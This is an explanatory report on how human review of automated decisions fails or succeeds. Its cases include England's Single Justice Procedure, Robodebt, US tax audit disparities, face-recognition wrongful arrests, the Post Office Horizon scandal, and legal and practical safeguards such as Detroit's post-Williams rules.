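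The pilot also reduced legal support by having three magistrates share one adviser. Advisers were supposed to check 75% of cases for errors but checked only 28%. In the final phase in London, magistrates dealt with 1,830 cases. Advisers checked fewer than 500, and the pilot recorded 14 errors. If the checks found all 14 and the unchecked cases had errors at the same rate, almost 40 more went unnoticed. Some of the pilot's errors came from software that filled in the wrong fine, which magistrates then had to spot.

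The courts service adopted the shared-adviser model anyway. Since November 2023, advisers working under it have given advice only when a magistrate asks, according to *HMCTS Rolls Out Non Police Operating Model* (2024), a bulletin from the court staff's union, PCS. In the London pilot, magistrates asked in 0.5% of cases, and a magistrate who has not noticed a legal problem has no reason to ask about it.

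### How one passenger exposed thousands of unlawful cases

In 2022 Christian Waters found the ticket machine at a railway station broken, so he travelled without a ticket and went to buy one at his destination. An enforcement officer stopped him in the queue. The train company, Northern, later used the Single Justice Procedure to prosecute him for deliberate fare evasion.

Members of an online rail forum told Waters that the law did not allow companies to use the procedure for that offence. Northern dropped the case, but Waters kept writing to the company and enlisted his MP. Several train companies had been making the same mistake for years.

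In 2024 the chief magistrate declared the prosecutions void. The government puts the number at about 60,000, while 2 Hare Court (2025), a barristers' chambers, says more than 74,000. Magistrates and their legal advisers had handled tens of thousands of these cases without stopping them.

A lawyer who looked up the offence in the first file could have identified the problem in all 60,000. Checking a few cases thoroughly can therefore be better than checking every case quickly, at least when every case has the same mistake.

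### Letters that prosecutors do not see

Defendants who plead guilty can send the court an explanation, known as mitigation. A magistrate reads it when deciding the case, but the prosecutor cannot see it first. The Ministry of Justice's *Oversight and regulation of private prosecutors in the criminal justice system consultation* (2025) acknowledges that some of these explanations showed that the prosecution was not in the public interest. A magistrate can send such a case back to the prosecutor, but has to notice the problem and decide to do so.

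In one case, a pensioner was accused of driving an uninsured car in February 2026. She wrote that she had believed she was fully insured until the end of March, but that the registration number on her policy had an F instead of an S. The court convicted her, according to Irish Legal News' *England*. If a prosecutor had read her letter first, a call to the insurer might have ended the case.

In the consultation, which ran from March to May 2025, the government suggested requiring prosecutors to read mitigation before the magistrate does, or to contact defendants before charging them. The BBC, which prosecutes people for not having a television licence, has reportedly called the first idea impractical. The government also proposed a binding code, enforced by inspections, for private prosecutors, which include train companies and public bodies such as the licensing agency.

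Independent review can change the outcome of a case. The Crown Prosecution Service, the main public prosecutor, can take over a private prosecution and stop it. In 2023–24 it stopped 20 of the 32 cases referred to it. Those cases were presumably more doubtful than most, so the same proportion would not apply to private prosecutions in general. But private prosecutors brought cases against more than 325,000 defendants in 2023, and almost none of those cases were reviewed in this way.

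Reform has been slow. In June 2025 the Ministry of Justice published its first detailed statistics on the procedure, and it has been redesigning the notice sent to defendants. But a year later the justice minister Sarah Sackman said the government was still considering the responses to its consultation (Sackman (2026), in *Private Prosecutions*).

### Treating silence as guilt

About 74% of defendants in the Single Justice Procedure enter no plea, according to the Ministry of Justice. If they do not respond within 21 days, the magistrate usually convicts them on the prosecutor's evidence. Robodebt put a similar burden on people who had left the benefit system. If they did not respond, the government could send debt collectors after them or take their tax refunds.

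Silence is evidence of guilt only if guilty people are more likely to stay silent than innocent people. Suppose an agency sends letters accusing 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 74% of the guilty and 74% of the innocent do not reply. Of the 740 who do not reply, 74 are innocent. That is 10%, the same share as among all the accused, so the agency learns nothing about guilt from their silence. If it penalises all 740 without looking at the evidence, it will penalise 74 innocent people.

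Some people prosecuted under the Single Justice Procedure never receive the notice. Prosecutors send it by ordinary post, have to prove only that they sent it, and send no reminder. People on lower incomes are less likely to respond. The rail regulator described a passenger who had successfully appealed against a penalty fare, then learned from a criminal records check four years later that a court had convicted them over it.

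People who did not know about the case against them can have it reopened by making a formal declaration. Gibbs estimates that hundreds do so, but the government has no figures. Reopening helps only those who eventually find out about the case, and a letter announcing the conviction may go to the same wrong address as the original notice.

### Did overload or saving money come first?

The four systems cut back on review for different reasons, and only Baltimore's resembles a simple shortage of reviewers.

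| System | Review that remained | Main reason for weak review | How errors came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | None in more than 20,000 cases | Unclear | Appeals, press reports and state reviews |
| Robodebt | Little or none before a notice went out | To recover more money | Complaints and a court ruling |
| Baltimore's cameras | A police officer's approval | Demand for revenue and too few staff | An audit leaked to a newspaper |
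| Single Justice Procedure | One magistrate, with legal advice on request | To save court time and money | A passenger's complaint about rail cases |

Robodebt is the clearest case of removing review for financial reasons. A minister proposed it as a budget measure in 2015, according to a library record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* says officials removed people from the process to pursue as many debts in a week as they usually did in a year. Under the old system, officials had limited the number of cases to what staff could check, so it had not collapsed under its workload.

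Too many tickets and too few staff seem to have weakened oversight in Baltimore, but the city had chosen to run such a large program. An inquiry described by The Real News Network found that the program was understaffed, too large and driven by money. *Baltimore, Maryland Inspector General Blasts Lack Of Camera Oversight*, an article on a motoring website, reports that the inspector general also raised the possibility of bribery. Hiring more officers to approve tickets would not have fixed that.

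In England, Parliament created the Single Justice Procedure after pressure to cut court costs, but the change seems to have added to the workload. Prosecuting then became easier, especially once organisations could send cases to court digitally. In the year that one train company adopted the new system, its charges against passengers rose eightfold. Railway cases under the procedure rose from 7,646 in the first quarter of 2019 to 27,427 in the first quarter of 2025.

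The resulting queue then became a reason to work faster. The Magistrates' Association supported having three magistrates share an adviser partly because it could help clear the backlog. By September 2025 magistrates' courts had a record 373,084 open cases, half of them under the Single Justice Procedure, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2025). More staff would help clear such a queue, but prosecutors could use the extra time to bring more cases.

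### The case for deciding simple offences quickly

Fast processing has advantages when few people dispute the facts. A driver who went through a red light may prefer to admit it online and pay the fine rather than take a day off work to attend court. Gibbs, a critic of the procedure, says it works well for people who admit minor offences. Fast processing also frees courts and prosecutors for serious crimes.

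Abolishing the Single Justice Procedure would not make every defendant respond. The courts service, HMCTS, says in its defence of the system, *Explaining the Single Justice Procedure in the magistrates' court* (2021), that English courts have tried absent defendants for more than 300 years. The Magistrates' Association makes the same point and notes that any defendant can ask for an open hearing. In The Independent, the association says the procedure handles the vast majority of cases effectively but can harm some of the most vulnerable people.

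About 24% of defendants plead guilty, about 2% plead not guilty, and the rest don't respond, so the low rate of not-guilty pleas doesn't show that almost nobody disputes the facts. The case for reduced review is strongest for those who plead guilty, because they have at least replied and had a chance to explain.

It also depends on the offence being simple. It is much easier to decide from a record whether a car was taxed on a particular date than whether someone had a good reason to leave home. During the pandemic, courts used the procedure for breaches of Covid rules, which changed often and allowed people to argue that they had a reasonable excuse. The Evening Standard found that one magistrate had dealt with 40 Covid cases in 15 minutes. A review by the courts service found errors in 10% of the cases it examined, and one by the Crown Prosecution Service found errors in 28%.

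A guilty plea can be mistaken too. For more than two years, Transport for London's website wrongly told passengers that intention did not matter for any ticketing offence. A reasonable excuse was a defence for people without a valid bus ticket, so some may have pleaded guilty when they had a good defence.

Parliament has already approved a system that would go further by letting people plead guilty to certain offences, receive a conviction and pay a standard fine entirely online. The government had not started using it by July 2025. It would suit a passenger who knowingly travelled without a ticket and wants to pay the fine. But a passenger who pleaded guilty after reading bad advice would have nowhere to explain what happened, and no magistrate would read the case.

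## Why do errors fall hardest on people with few resources?

Software searches some people's faces and records more than others', agencies often pursue the cheapest cases, and many people cannot afford to fight a wrong accusation. Any of these can concentrate errors on people with little money, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. The best measurements come from US tax audits, where the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers three to five times as often as other taxpayers. There is much less evidence that busy reviewers widen such gaps.

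### Whose faces and records the software searches

A face recognition search can return only people whose photographs are in the database. Suppose one in five adults in a poor neighbourhood has an arrest photo on file, compared with one in twenty in a richer one. Even if the software is equally accurate for both groups, an innocent adult from the poor neighbourhood is four times as likely to come up as a false match.

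Who appears in a database of arrest photos depends on where police make arrests as well as on who commits crimes. In Oakland, drug arrests were far more common in some low-income neighbourhoods than estimated drug use would explain. People from those neighbourhoods would therefore be over-represented when police search arrest photos for suspects in unrelated crimes. This is an inference, because the known wrongful arrests are too few to show how much the make-up of the databases contributed. Searching driving licence photos instead would spread the risk more evenly, but it would also expose many more innocent people to false matches.

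Camera location matters in the same way. It may partly explain why most of the false alerts in London involved Black people, but to find out, researchers would need to know who walked past the cameras.

People who claim benefits also have to give the government details about their income and household that others don't. For example, only people who had claimed benefits could receive a false Robodebt notice.

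Gaps in records can also cause errors. The IRS uses birth records to check whether taxpayers can claim credits for a child. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found that these records were substantially more likely to lack the father's identity when a Black taxpayer claimed the child.

### How researchers measured the racial gap in tax audits

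Tax audits rarely lead to criminal charges, but the IRS, like an overloaded police force, must choose which flags to pursue, and it keeps much better records. Elzayn and colleagues studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits.

The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood:

probability that a taxpayer is Black = B ÷ (B + N)

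B is the Black share of the population multiplied by the shares of Black people who have that first name, have that surname and live in that neighbourhood. N is the same calculation for everyone else. The formula assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated within each group, which is not quite true.

They then estimated the gap in two ways. One method counts someone with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This mixes the two groups, so it tends to understate the gap. The other fits a straight line to show how audit rates rise with the probability of being Black. It tends to overstate the gap, because a name or neighbourhood may also indicate a low income, which can affect audits regardless of race.

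The true gap should lie between the two estimates. To test this, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and found that the errors did run in opposite directions. Nationally, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points.

### Cheap audits of low-income families

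Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit (EITC), a payment for workers on low or moderate incomes. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 to a family with three or more children. About 19% of taxpayers claimed it, but in recent years at least about 40% of individual audits have focused on their returns.

Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, and the IRS audits claimants at a higher rate than other taxpayers. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, which cites the 2023 version of the study, attributes only 15% of the gap to this. Nearly 80% came from the IRS auditing Black claimants more than other claimants. The IRS also audited Black claimants more often than others who had underpaid by similar amounts, so larger underpayments alone don't explain the difference.

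Elzayn and colleagues used almost 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate other ways of selecting which claimants to audit. The table shows the results when the IRS audits about 1.45% of claimants, as it did in 2014.

| Returns selected | Audit rate for Black claimants | Audit rate for other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted errors in credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
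| Largest actual errors in credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The rows based on actual errors are only benchmarks, because nobody knows the errors before an audit. But the predictions used much the same information the IRS had, and the direction of the gap depended on what the software was designed to detect.

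Mistakes about which children a person could claim led to large credit errors and were more common on Black claimants' returns. One likely reason is that people often cannot claim an unmarried partner's child, even one they help support. The largest total underpayments came from people, disproportionately not Black, who hid so much business income that they seemed poor enough for the credit.

Audits of credits are also much cheaper. The IRS spent about $370 to audit a claimant with substantial business income, compared with $23 for other claimants, so it could do about 16 simple audits for the price of one complicated one.

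That doesn't prove the IRS chose its targets to save money. The high audit rate for claimants dates from a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit and the Clinton administration promised stricter enforcement. Elzayn and colleagues also calculated that harder audits would uncover more extra tax than they would add in costs. Cost matters most in the short term, because an agency with a fixed number of trained examiners would have to audit fewer people if it took on harder audits.

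Software selected about three-quarters of the audited claimants in 2014 without a person reviewing its choices. The IRS conducted 94% of claimant audits by post, and it generally refuses the credit if the taxpayer does not answer. As with MiDAS and the Single Justice Procedure, someone can therefore lose the case by missing a letter.

Unanswered audit letters may also affect who gets audited next. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned that the IRS partly uses past results to plan new audits. A family that moved and never saw the letter is counted in those results alongside people who broke the rules. The IRS could then select more people like that family, and its officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond.

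### What the IRS changed

The IRS (2023) told Congress in a letter that its own research supported the general findings. It then cut the number of EITC audits it started by 53%, from 183,607 in the 2023 financial year to 86,521 in 2024. The figures come from *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (TIGTA, 2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes.

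The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and filled in many of the missing details about parents, but details about fathers are often still missing, especially if they are Black or Hispanic. In August 2024 the agency began testing software that selects claimants with doubtful business expenses for audits by mail. If the software works, the IRS could investigate more business income without as many expensive audits.

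TIGTA found that by May 2025 the IRS had no results on the racial gap and had set no goal for reducing it. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) had called the changes promising, but its advisers lacked the data to judge whether the changes would work.

Since then the IRS has lost many of its auditors. Audits of partnerships fell by 76% between 2023 and 2025, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). The IRS's chief executive told lawmakers that technology was helping the agency choose audits more efficiently. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* predicts that the smaller agency will favour easy cases such as claims for refundable credits.

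So far, the figures for individuals do not show a clear shift towards poorer people. CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025* reports that new audits fell by 30% in the 2025 financial year, and by 27% for people with incomes above $400,000. But *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reports that the richest and poorest people still face far more audits than people on middle incomes. These figures do not show whether the racial gap has narrowed.

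### Too little time for a defence

Once police have charged someone, the defence lawyer may be the only person with a strong reason to look for a mistake in the flag. People who cannot afford a lawyer often depend on a government-paid public defender. Guidelines from 1973 allowed a defender up to 150 felony cases a year, or about 14 hours for each.

The *National Public Defense Workload Study*, which the research organisation RAND and three legal bodies published in 2023, recommended allowing 35 hours for even a low-level felony, which would limit a defender to 59 such cases a year. The standards include time to review evidence from phones, surveillance cameras and body cameras, according to Law360's *Public Defenders Are 'Dangerously' Overworked, Report Finds*. Police can now use software to search hours of recordings, while a defender without it may have to watch them all.

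The ACLU of Southern California, a campaign group, says Los Angeles defenders have caseloads requiring at least 4,160 hours of work a year, about twice what a full-time lawyer works. The national standards rely heavily on 33 experts' judgement of how long good work takes. These standards are reasonable evidence that defenders are overloaded, but they do not show how many innocent clients a typical defender fails to clear.

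Challenging software may also require an expert, whom a wealthier defendant can hire. Courts can pay for one when a defendant has no money, but the defendant's lawyer usually has to find time to ask and explain why the case needs an expert.

Jail adds pressure to plead guilty, because a defendant facing a minor charge may get home sooner that way than by waiting for a trial. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, studied defendants in Philadelphia and Miami whose release depended partly on which judge they got. Release before trial reduced their chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, mainly because fewer pleaded guilty.

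Some of those who pleaded guilty in jail had presumably committed the crime, so we can't infer from the result how many innocent people pleaded guilty. It does show that being unable to pay bail can affect the verdict. Even Jalil Richardson, who had a documented alibi, spent 86 days in custody, and someone with weaker proof might have taken a plea deal.

### Guilty pleas before a laboratory test

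Roadside drug tests show how a guilty plea can replace a check of the evidence. An officer puts a suspicious substance into a small kit of chemicals, and a change of colour suggests an illegal drug. Like a software face match, the result is only a lead. A laboratory can test the substance properly, but some defendants plead guilty before it does.

US police use these tests in about 773,000 drug arrests a year, according to *Guilty Until Proven Innocent*, a national survey by Miller, Heaton and Sturges (2023). It estimates that around 30,000 of those arrests, or about 1 in 26, involve people who had no illegal drugs. Nobody knows the true error rate, and the estimate relies on incomplete data from state laboratories and other sources, as *Reason* notes.

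Black Americans experience these wrongful arrests at three times the per capita rate of white Americans. Tests that are equally accurate for both groups can still produce that gap. If police test one group three times as often, the same error rate will produce three times as many false positives.

According to High Times' *Study Finds Field Drug Test False Positive Results Lead to Wrongful Arrests*, Miller and colleagues recommend a laboratory test whenever a court accepts a guilty plea, and want police to release people accused of possession until the result arrives. Releasing them would reduce the pressure to plead guilty even if the laboratory had a long queue.

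### Matches that defendants never hear about

Defendants cannot challenge a face recognition search that they don't know about. In a 2024 investigation, The Washington Post found that fewer than 7% of people arrested in Miami after such a search had been told about it. Police reports often used vague phrases such as "investigative means" instead of mentioning the search. Even an excellent lawyer who reads such a report may not ask for the search results.

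A New Jersey appeals court took a strong position on disclosure in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). New Jersey analysts had searched for a match to a suspect in an armed robbery and found none. New York police then ran their own search and proposed Francisco Arteaga, whom witnesses picked out from photographs.

The court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the software and its error rates, the images the analyst used and the other possible matches. These details could reveal a more likely suspect or show that someone had edited a poor image before the search. The ruling does not bind courts in other states, and it is of little use to a defendant who never learns that a search took place.

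### The Post Office Horizon scandal

In the late 1990s the British Post Office began using accounting software called Horizon in its branches. Faults in the software could make it look as if money had gone missing. The Post Office expected sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran many branches, to cover these apparent shortfalls, and it prosecuted many of them.

Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the Horizon software, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). They had convicted 90 in the previous 11 years, so the yearly rate rose more than sixfold. Someone who trusted the software could take the increase as proof that it was catching thieves who would previously have gone undetected.

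English law made the software harder to challenge. Until 2000, anyone who used computer evidence in a criminal case had to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office was among those who wanted to change this rule. Parliament repealed it, and courts now presume that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this as a presumption that "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

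That is a reasonable starting point for a shop's till receipt that nobody disputes, but a sub-postmaster who disputed a shortfall needed technical records held by the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, and an expert to interpret them. Some sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting so that prosecutors would drop a theft charge.

Few sub-postmasters could match the Post Office's resources, though they were not necessarily poor. The case turned in their favour after 555 of them sued as a group, using money from an outside funder. In 2019 a High Court judge ruled that Horizon had contained faults that could cause shortfalls. The Post Office paid about £58 million to settle the case, but legal and funding costs took most of it. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million defending Horizon, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and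 Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

Parliament passed a law quashing Horizon convictions in May 2024, but some cases remain unresolved. The benefits department had prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support, and in July 2026 critics were still complaining that reviews of those cases were slow, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). Beamish said the Post Office is also opposing the first appeal over Capture, the system that preceded Horizon.

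The presumption that computers work properly was still in force in March 2026, more than a year after the government began consulting on it. Peers debating the Victims and Courts Bill expected a change to court procedure that would leave the presumption in place. One of them, Baroness Kidron, called the change a "quick fix" and asked how people could prove a fault without access to the system that produced the evidence.

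The Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* explains that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every computer was working, which gives the government a practical reason for caution. Probable Futures, an academic project, proposes stricter scrutiny for complex systems that work with probabilities than for regulated devices that follow fixed rules. Face recognition would presumably face the stricter scrutiny, while evidence from a breath-testing machine could remain easy to use in court.

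### Does overload make the inequality worse?

No studies seem to directly measure whether busier reviewers make prosecutions less equal. Yang's research on judge shortages comes closest. Defendants with private lawyers benefited more from the shortages than those with court-appointed lawyers, but the research concerned overloaded courts, not people checking automated flags.

Overload could widen the gap between people with private lawyers and people with public defenders, even if reviewers treated everyone alike. Suppose detectives wrongly arrest ten people from each group. The private lawyers clear eight of their clients and the public defenders clear five, leaving two and five people wrongly charged. If busier detectives make twice as many wrongful arrests in each group, and the lawyers clear the same proportions, four and ten people will be left wrongly charged, and the gap will double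 from three people to six.

Each step in that argument is plausible, but nobody has measured them all in the same system. The tax study measured who faced audits, not how busy examiners were. The Horizon case shows how hard it can be to challenge a computer's records, but the main problems were faith in the software and the Post Office's control of the evidence, not overworked investigators.

Human review can add its own inequality, as when Kentucky judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. Automation can reduce this inequality by giving officials less choice. Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, used phone location data to estimate who drives on Chicago's roads. On roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of speed camera tickets but made up about 70%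 of the drivers police stopped.

Police stop drivers for more than speeding, so the two figures do not compare identical offences. The comparison also does not account for where the cameras are, and a city that put most of them in Black neighbourhoods would still ticket more Black drivers overall. Even so, the large difference suggests that cameras can select drivers more evenly than officers do. The penalty is still unequal, because a fixed fine takes a larger share of a poor driver's income and contesting a wrong ticket may cost a day's pay.

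## Which rules and working practices make human review effective?

Human review is most likely to work when rules require evidence from outside the software and reviewers have the time and authority to act on it. EU law requires competent reviewers but sets no limit on how many flags each one handles. After a wrongful arrest, Detroit adopted stricter rules that require police to have independent evidence before a face recognition match can lead to a line-up or an arrest. Detroit police ran nine face recognition searches in 2025, down from about 100 in 2023, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site.

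### What European and British law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The GDPR covers companies and benefit agencies, but police work falls under a separate directive. Article 11 of that directive prohibits fully automated decisions that harm someone, unless a law permits them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention.

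The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an agency could have someone approve every flag without reading it and argue that a person had decided. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A fraud score that caseworkers nearly always follow might count as a decision for the same reason. But the case concerned credit and the GDPR, so it does not settle how the police directive applies to a face match.

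*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that reviewers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and reverse their output. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could include enough time, but neither article sets a maximum caseload, and Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources.

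An extra rule for biometric identification, which includes face recognition, requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. One of the two can be the person operating the system, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. However, EU or national law can exempt the police from the rule as disproportionate.

Article 26 also forbids police to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a search of recorded footage. A court or similar authority must usually approve a targeted search for a suspect within 48 hours. But police do not need approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts linked to the offence. That exception probably covers a search for an unknown thief filmed by a shop's camera, the kind of search that led to many of the known wrongful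 arrests in the United States.

None of these AI Act duties apply yet, because an amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless the design changes significantly before then, according to the compliance company Modulos.

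Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automated decisions than the GDPR does, as long as people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene. It treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so a routine signature should not count. Police can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

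### American rules

At least 15 US states restrict or regulate police use of face recognition, BridgeDetroit reports. In Washington State, agency decisions that have legal effects must be reviewed by trained people with the power to change the outcome. Maryland does not let police use a match as their only basis for probable cause.

Two states also regulate police reports written with AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Utah requires the author to certify that they checked the report for accuracy, and California requires agencies to keep the AI's first draft and a record of later changes. California's rule is more useful to an auditor, who can see whether the officer corrected anything.

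### Does requiring a reviewer make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make flawed software seem acceptable. An agency can point to the reviewer as a safeguard when it buys a tool, and the vendor can blame the reviewer when the tool makes a mistake.

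Green proposes requiring agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it is appropriate and that evidence supports their planned form of human review. The public would then have a say in whether to approve the plan.

People can review software well under the right conditions. Child welfare workers in Pennsylvania overruled mistaken labels more often than correct ones, and they could listen to callers and look up original records. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) lists several such conditions, including what reviewers know about the system, what they can change and whether they can stay focused on the task.

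Green's criticism is most convincing for predictions, because a reviewer has little to check them against. It is less convincing for face matches, since a detective needs no special insight to ask an employer for the suspect's time cards. But a law that only requires a reviewer does not give the detective time to check. Green has said that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi 2025, *Green*).

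An agency also needs a way to check whether its reviewers are succeeding. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist can confirm that reviewers attended a training course, but not that they catch mistakes.

### What better review costs

The message-scanning company from the earlier example illustrates how much time different practices take. After raising its threshold, it receives about 5,700 flags a month. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes 950 of its reviewers' 1,200 hours. Suppose the reviewers refer 750 of the flags to the police. The task times in the table are assumptions.

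| Practice | Failure it addresses | Extra time per month |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting flags to review capacity | Rushed and skipped checks | None, but the software misses more offences |
| A first judgement before seeing the software's score (1 minute per flag) | Automation bias | 95 hours |
| A second reviewer for each referral (10 minutes) | One reviewer's mistakes | 125 hours |
| Written reasons for every decision (2 minutes) | Rubber-stamping and fear of blame | 190 hours |
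| 100 planted test cases (10 minutes each) | Lapsing attention | 17 hours |
| An audit of 100 decisions (30 minutes each) | Errors that nobody discovers | 50 hours |
| Published override and error rates | Lack of outside scrutiny | A few hours, if audits already exist |

All these practices together would take almost 480 hours, but the company has only 250 to spare. It would need four more reviewers to adopt them all and keep the same slack for busy weeks.

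The other practices depend on **limiting the number of flags**. At the company's original threshold, which produced 50,945 flags, first judgements alone, at one minute each, would have taken 71% of the reviewers' time. The company should also review a random sample of messages below the threshold, or it won't know what the limit causes it to miss.

The FBI requires fingerprint examiners to record what they see in a crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's. It introduced this rule after a misidentification in 2004, when a computer search compared a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings with the FBI's database and returned 20 candidates. An examiner picked Brandon Mayfield, an innocent lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that examiners had started to see details in the blurred print that came from Mayfield's.

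An experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) supports this approach. People relied less on wrong advice from an AI when the design made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. They also liked the most effective designs least, so reviewers may resist them. The method is harder to use on flagged messages, because reviewers know the software flagged everything in the queue. The company could hide the score and mix in some messages the software did not flag.

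A second reviewer should work without knowing the first reviewer's answer. Two more FBI examiners and an outside expert wrongly agreed that the Madrid print was Mayfield's, and the FBI examiners knew that a colleague had already declared a match.

Even then, both reviewers may make the same mistake. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers accepted 21% of the false face matches that got through the strictest settings. If two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only about 4% of these matches. The real figure would probably be higher, because some strangers look so alike that they would fool almost anyone. A second reviewer would help more by checking an alibi than by looking at the same two faces.

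**Written reasons.** If reviewers have to explain only their overrides, agreeing with the software is less work. Requiring reasons for every decision removes that incentive to agree, though busy reviewers may paste in the same sentence each time. A form on which reviewers must cite specific evidence, such as phone records or a DNA match, is harder to fill in without checking anything.

**Planted test cases.** Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to test screeners. Planted cases could also reduce the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare ones afterwards.

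Experienced police officers missed many planted errors in a Carnegie Mellon University exercise described by the Federation of American Scientists. One report falsely described a suspect as holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI-written text, so trained officers might do better. The police technology company Axon already sells a product that plants errors in draft reports, but those errors may differ too much from an AI's real mistakes to be a good test.

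This test gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If the company's reviewers miss 20 of 100 planted cases, their true miss rate is probably between 12% and 28%. Each of the ten reviewers would see only about ten planted cases a month, too few to judge anyone individually. The company must also make sure no planted case reaches the police.

Auditors should sample dismissed flags as well as approved ones, because reviewers can make mistakes with both. Even a small audit can reveal a serious problem. In Baltimore, one day's speed camera tickets were enough to show that the city's claimed error rate was far too low. Police in Boulder, Colorado, tried comparing AI-written reports with video footage every month.

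Reviewers should also learn what their reviews lead to. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who checked an AI teaching assistant's conversations for three months. The tutors were required to give feedback on only five conversations a week, but they found the work repetitive and did not know whether their corrections mattered. A better interface made the task more stimulating but left them just as unsure. A moderator who never learns what happened to a referral may also be unsure whether the work matters, even with a short queue.

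Agencies should publish their error rates, their override rates and the number of cases they audited. Otherwise, an agency that barely looks for mistakes may seem more accurate than one that looks hard.

### Detroit's rules after the Williams case

Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested over stolen watches, settled his lawsuit against the city in June 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the agreement and the new police rules. They work as follows:

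1. A detective can request a search only for certain serious crimes, such as robbery, homicide or a first-degree home invasion.
2. An examiner rejects unsuitable images. If the search produces a lead, a second examiner and a supervisor must also approve it.
3. Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that independent evidence links the suspect to the crime.
4. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photos one at a time. The witness must have seen the offender in person, and the line-up cannot include the photo that the software found.
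5. Before an arrest or a warrant request, the detective needs reliable evidence beyond the match and the line-up, plus written approval from two commanders.
6. If prosecutors bring charges, the police must give them the records of the search.

Several of these rules address what went wrong for Williams. The shop employee who picked him from six photographs had not been there during the theft. The new rules would have barred her from making the identification and barred the police from running a search over a shop theft.

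The search records must also state how many other photos of the suspect are in the database. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) explains that these are photos the software searched but did not return as a lead. If the database held six photos of a man and the software matched only one, a reviewer would have a reason to doubt the match.

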